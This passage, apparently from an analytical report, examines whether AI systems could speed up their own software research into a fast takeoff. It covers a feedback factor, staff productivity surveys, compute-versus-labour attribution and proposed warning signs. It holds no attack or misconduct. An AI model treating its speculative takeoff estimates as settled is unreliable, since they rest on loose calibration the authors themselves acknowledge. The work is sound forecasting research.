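Here $r$ is the return to software research, $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and $k$ is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). The product measures the effect of one full cycle of the loop, in which better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and more research improves software.

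They set $r$ at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, and they estimate $k$ at 6.5. Acceleration can then sustain itself only if $u$ is above $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must make research roughly 15 percent more productive.

To see how close AI is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model found no clear productivity gain for engineers from using AI. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold; reaching it would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues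 also think the staff's estimate is very likely too high.

The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed rate of software progress. Anson Ho's best guess, for example, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still grew threefold, $r$ would be about 2.1. The table shows $F$ under both assumptions.

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | $F$ if efficiency grows 3 times a year | $F$ if it grows 10 times a year |
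|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the last figure passes the threshold, and it probably overstates the gain. Research also needs computation, so a fourfold gain for the staff raises research effort less than fourfold. By Greenblatt's formula, research effort would rise about 2.1-fold, close to the first row. A tenfold rate of software progress also doesn't necessarily mean $r$ is 2.1, because research effort may have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

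Better data on training runs could help decide between the columns. With $k$ at 6.5, the index's recent rise of about 15 points a year implies that effective compute has grown tenfold a year. That growth could come from a tenfold gain in efficiency with no growth in training computation, or from a threefold gain with 3.3 times as much computation. Data on training computation since 2024 are scarce, but the companies that have them could publish them.

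In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9 percent figure is also an average over more than a year, so the most recent points may have added much more to research than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising.

Feedback matters even when $F$ is below 1. If $g_0$ is the rate at which software would improve without feedback and $F$ stays constant, the model implies a long-run rate of

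$$g = \frac{g_0}{1-F}$$

At an $F$ of 0.59, software eventually improves 2.4 times as fast as it would without feedback, and at 0.8 it improves five times as fast. A laboratory's progress could therefore become several times faster and then settle at a steady pace.

Conversely, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that a similar quantity, a "reproduction number" for improvements, can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. For example, if each improvement led to another 1.1 times as large and a development cycle took three months, improvements would take about 22 months to double in size. During the first few cycles, this process would be very hard to distinguish from a steady one.

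AI might also speed up its own improvement in only a narrow set of skills. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. AI could then get rapidly better at making training code efficient while improving much more slowly at running a business or treating patients. In that case, AI research would take off but AI's effect on the world would not yet do so, unless the faster research produced a method that helped with everything else.

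### Telling AI labour from extra computation

When a laboratory's progress speeds up, it has usually also bought more chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the speedup came from AI. Kwa considers a case in which computation grows eightfold in two years while AI makes each researcher 3.5 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, progress would be about 5.1 times as fast, with AI labour contributing a factor of 2 and computation a factor of about 2.5. This case would only just meet Anthropic's test, which looks for a doubling caused by AI. METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic has the same difficulty, because we can't tell from a steeper capability index what made it steeper.

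In January 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, proposed and graded signs to watch for. Its author thought the most immediate sign would be shortening doubling times for algorithmic progress inside laboratories, but that growing computation would make these hard to interpret. The table gives the main proposals.

| Evidence | Weight |
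|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after chip supply nears its limits | Strong |
| A good randomised trial shows that research labour brings compounding gains | Strong |
| Academics and others with few chips keep making large contributions | Strong |
| Methods developed in small experiments work in large models | Strong |
| Laboratories with less computation keep up through talent | Medium |
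| AI coding tools make researchers much more productive | Weak |

Most of what the laboratories published in 2026 belongs in the last row. The post's author gives coding gains little weight because research taste, the ability to pick promising ideas, will probably be the main constraint once AI does all the coding. Anthropic's test of choosing the next step comes closer to measuring research taste, but it is small and Claude graded it.

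The test in the first row has not happened yet, because the world's stock of AI chips is still growing fast even though computing power is scarce. Restrictions at a single laboratory don't provide a clean test either. When OpenAI tightened the rules for work on its Astra models in August 2026, the computation it allocated to their reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent within a week. Work on other models used about 85 percent of the freed computation, so the total hardly changed.

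Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories test how easily labour can replace computation by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. But doubling the researchers has nearly the same effect whether or not labour can easily replace computation, so managers' guesses would probably be too imprecise to distinguish the two cases. Using AI agents as the extra labour seems more promising, because a laboratory could give one team a hundred times as many agents as another without hiring anyone.

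Even a clear result might not hold for long. The LessWrong post, like Thorstad, treats current returns as weak evidence about later ones. One commenter argued that a takeoff might depend on some ability that AI can expand but people can't, such as learning from far fewer experiments. Measuring research before AI gains that ability would then be like estimating how fast COVID-19 would spread from the number of years before it appeared.

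The post's author replied that early AI researchers, still managed by people, would probably behave much like a larger human workforce. Weak returns now would therefore make a takeoff less likely by making the first round of compounding harder to start. This is a good reason to keep measuring $F$ as new models arrive, but a low value for one year's models is only limited evidence about the next year's.
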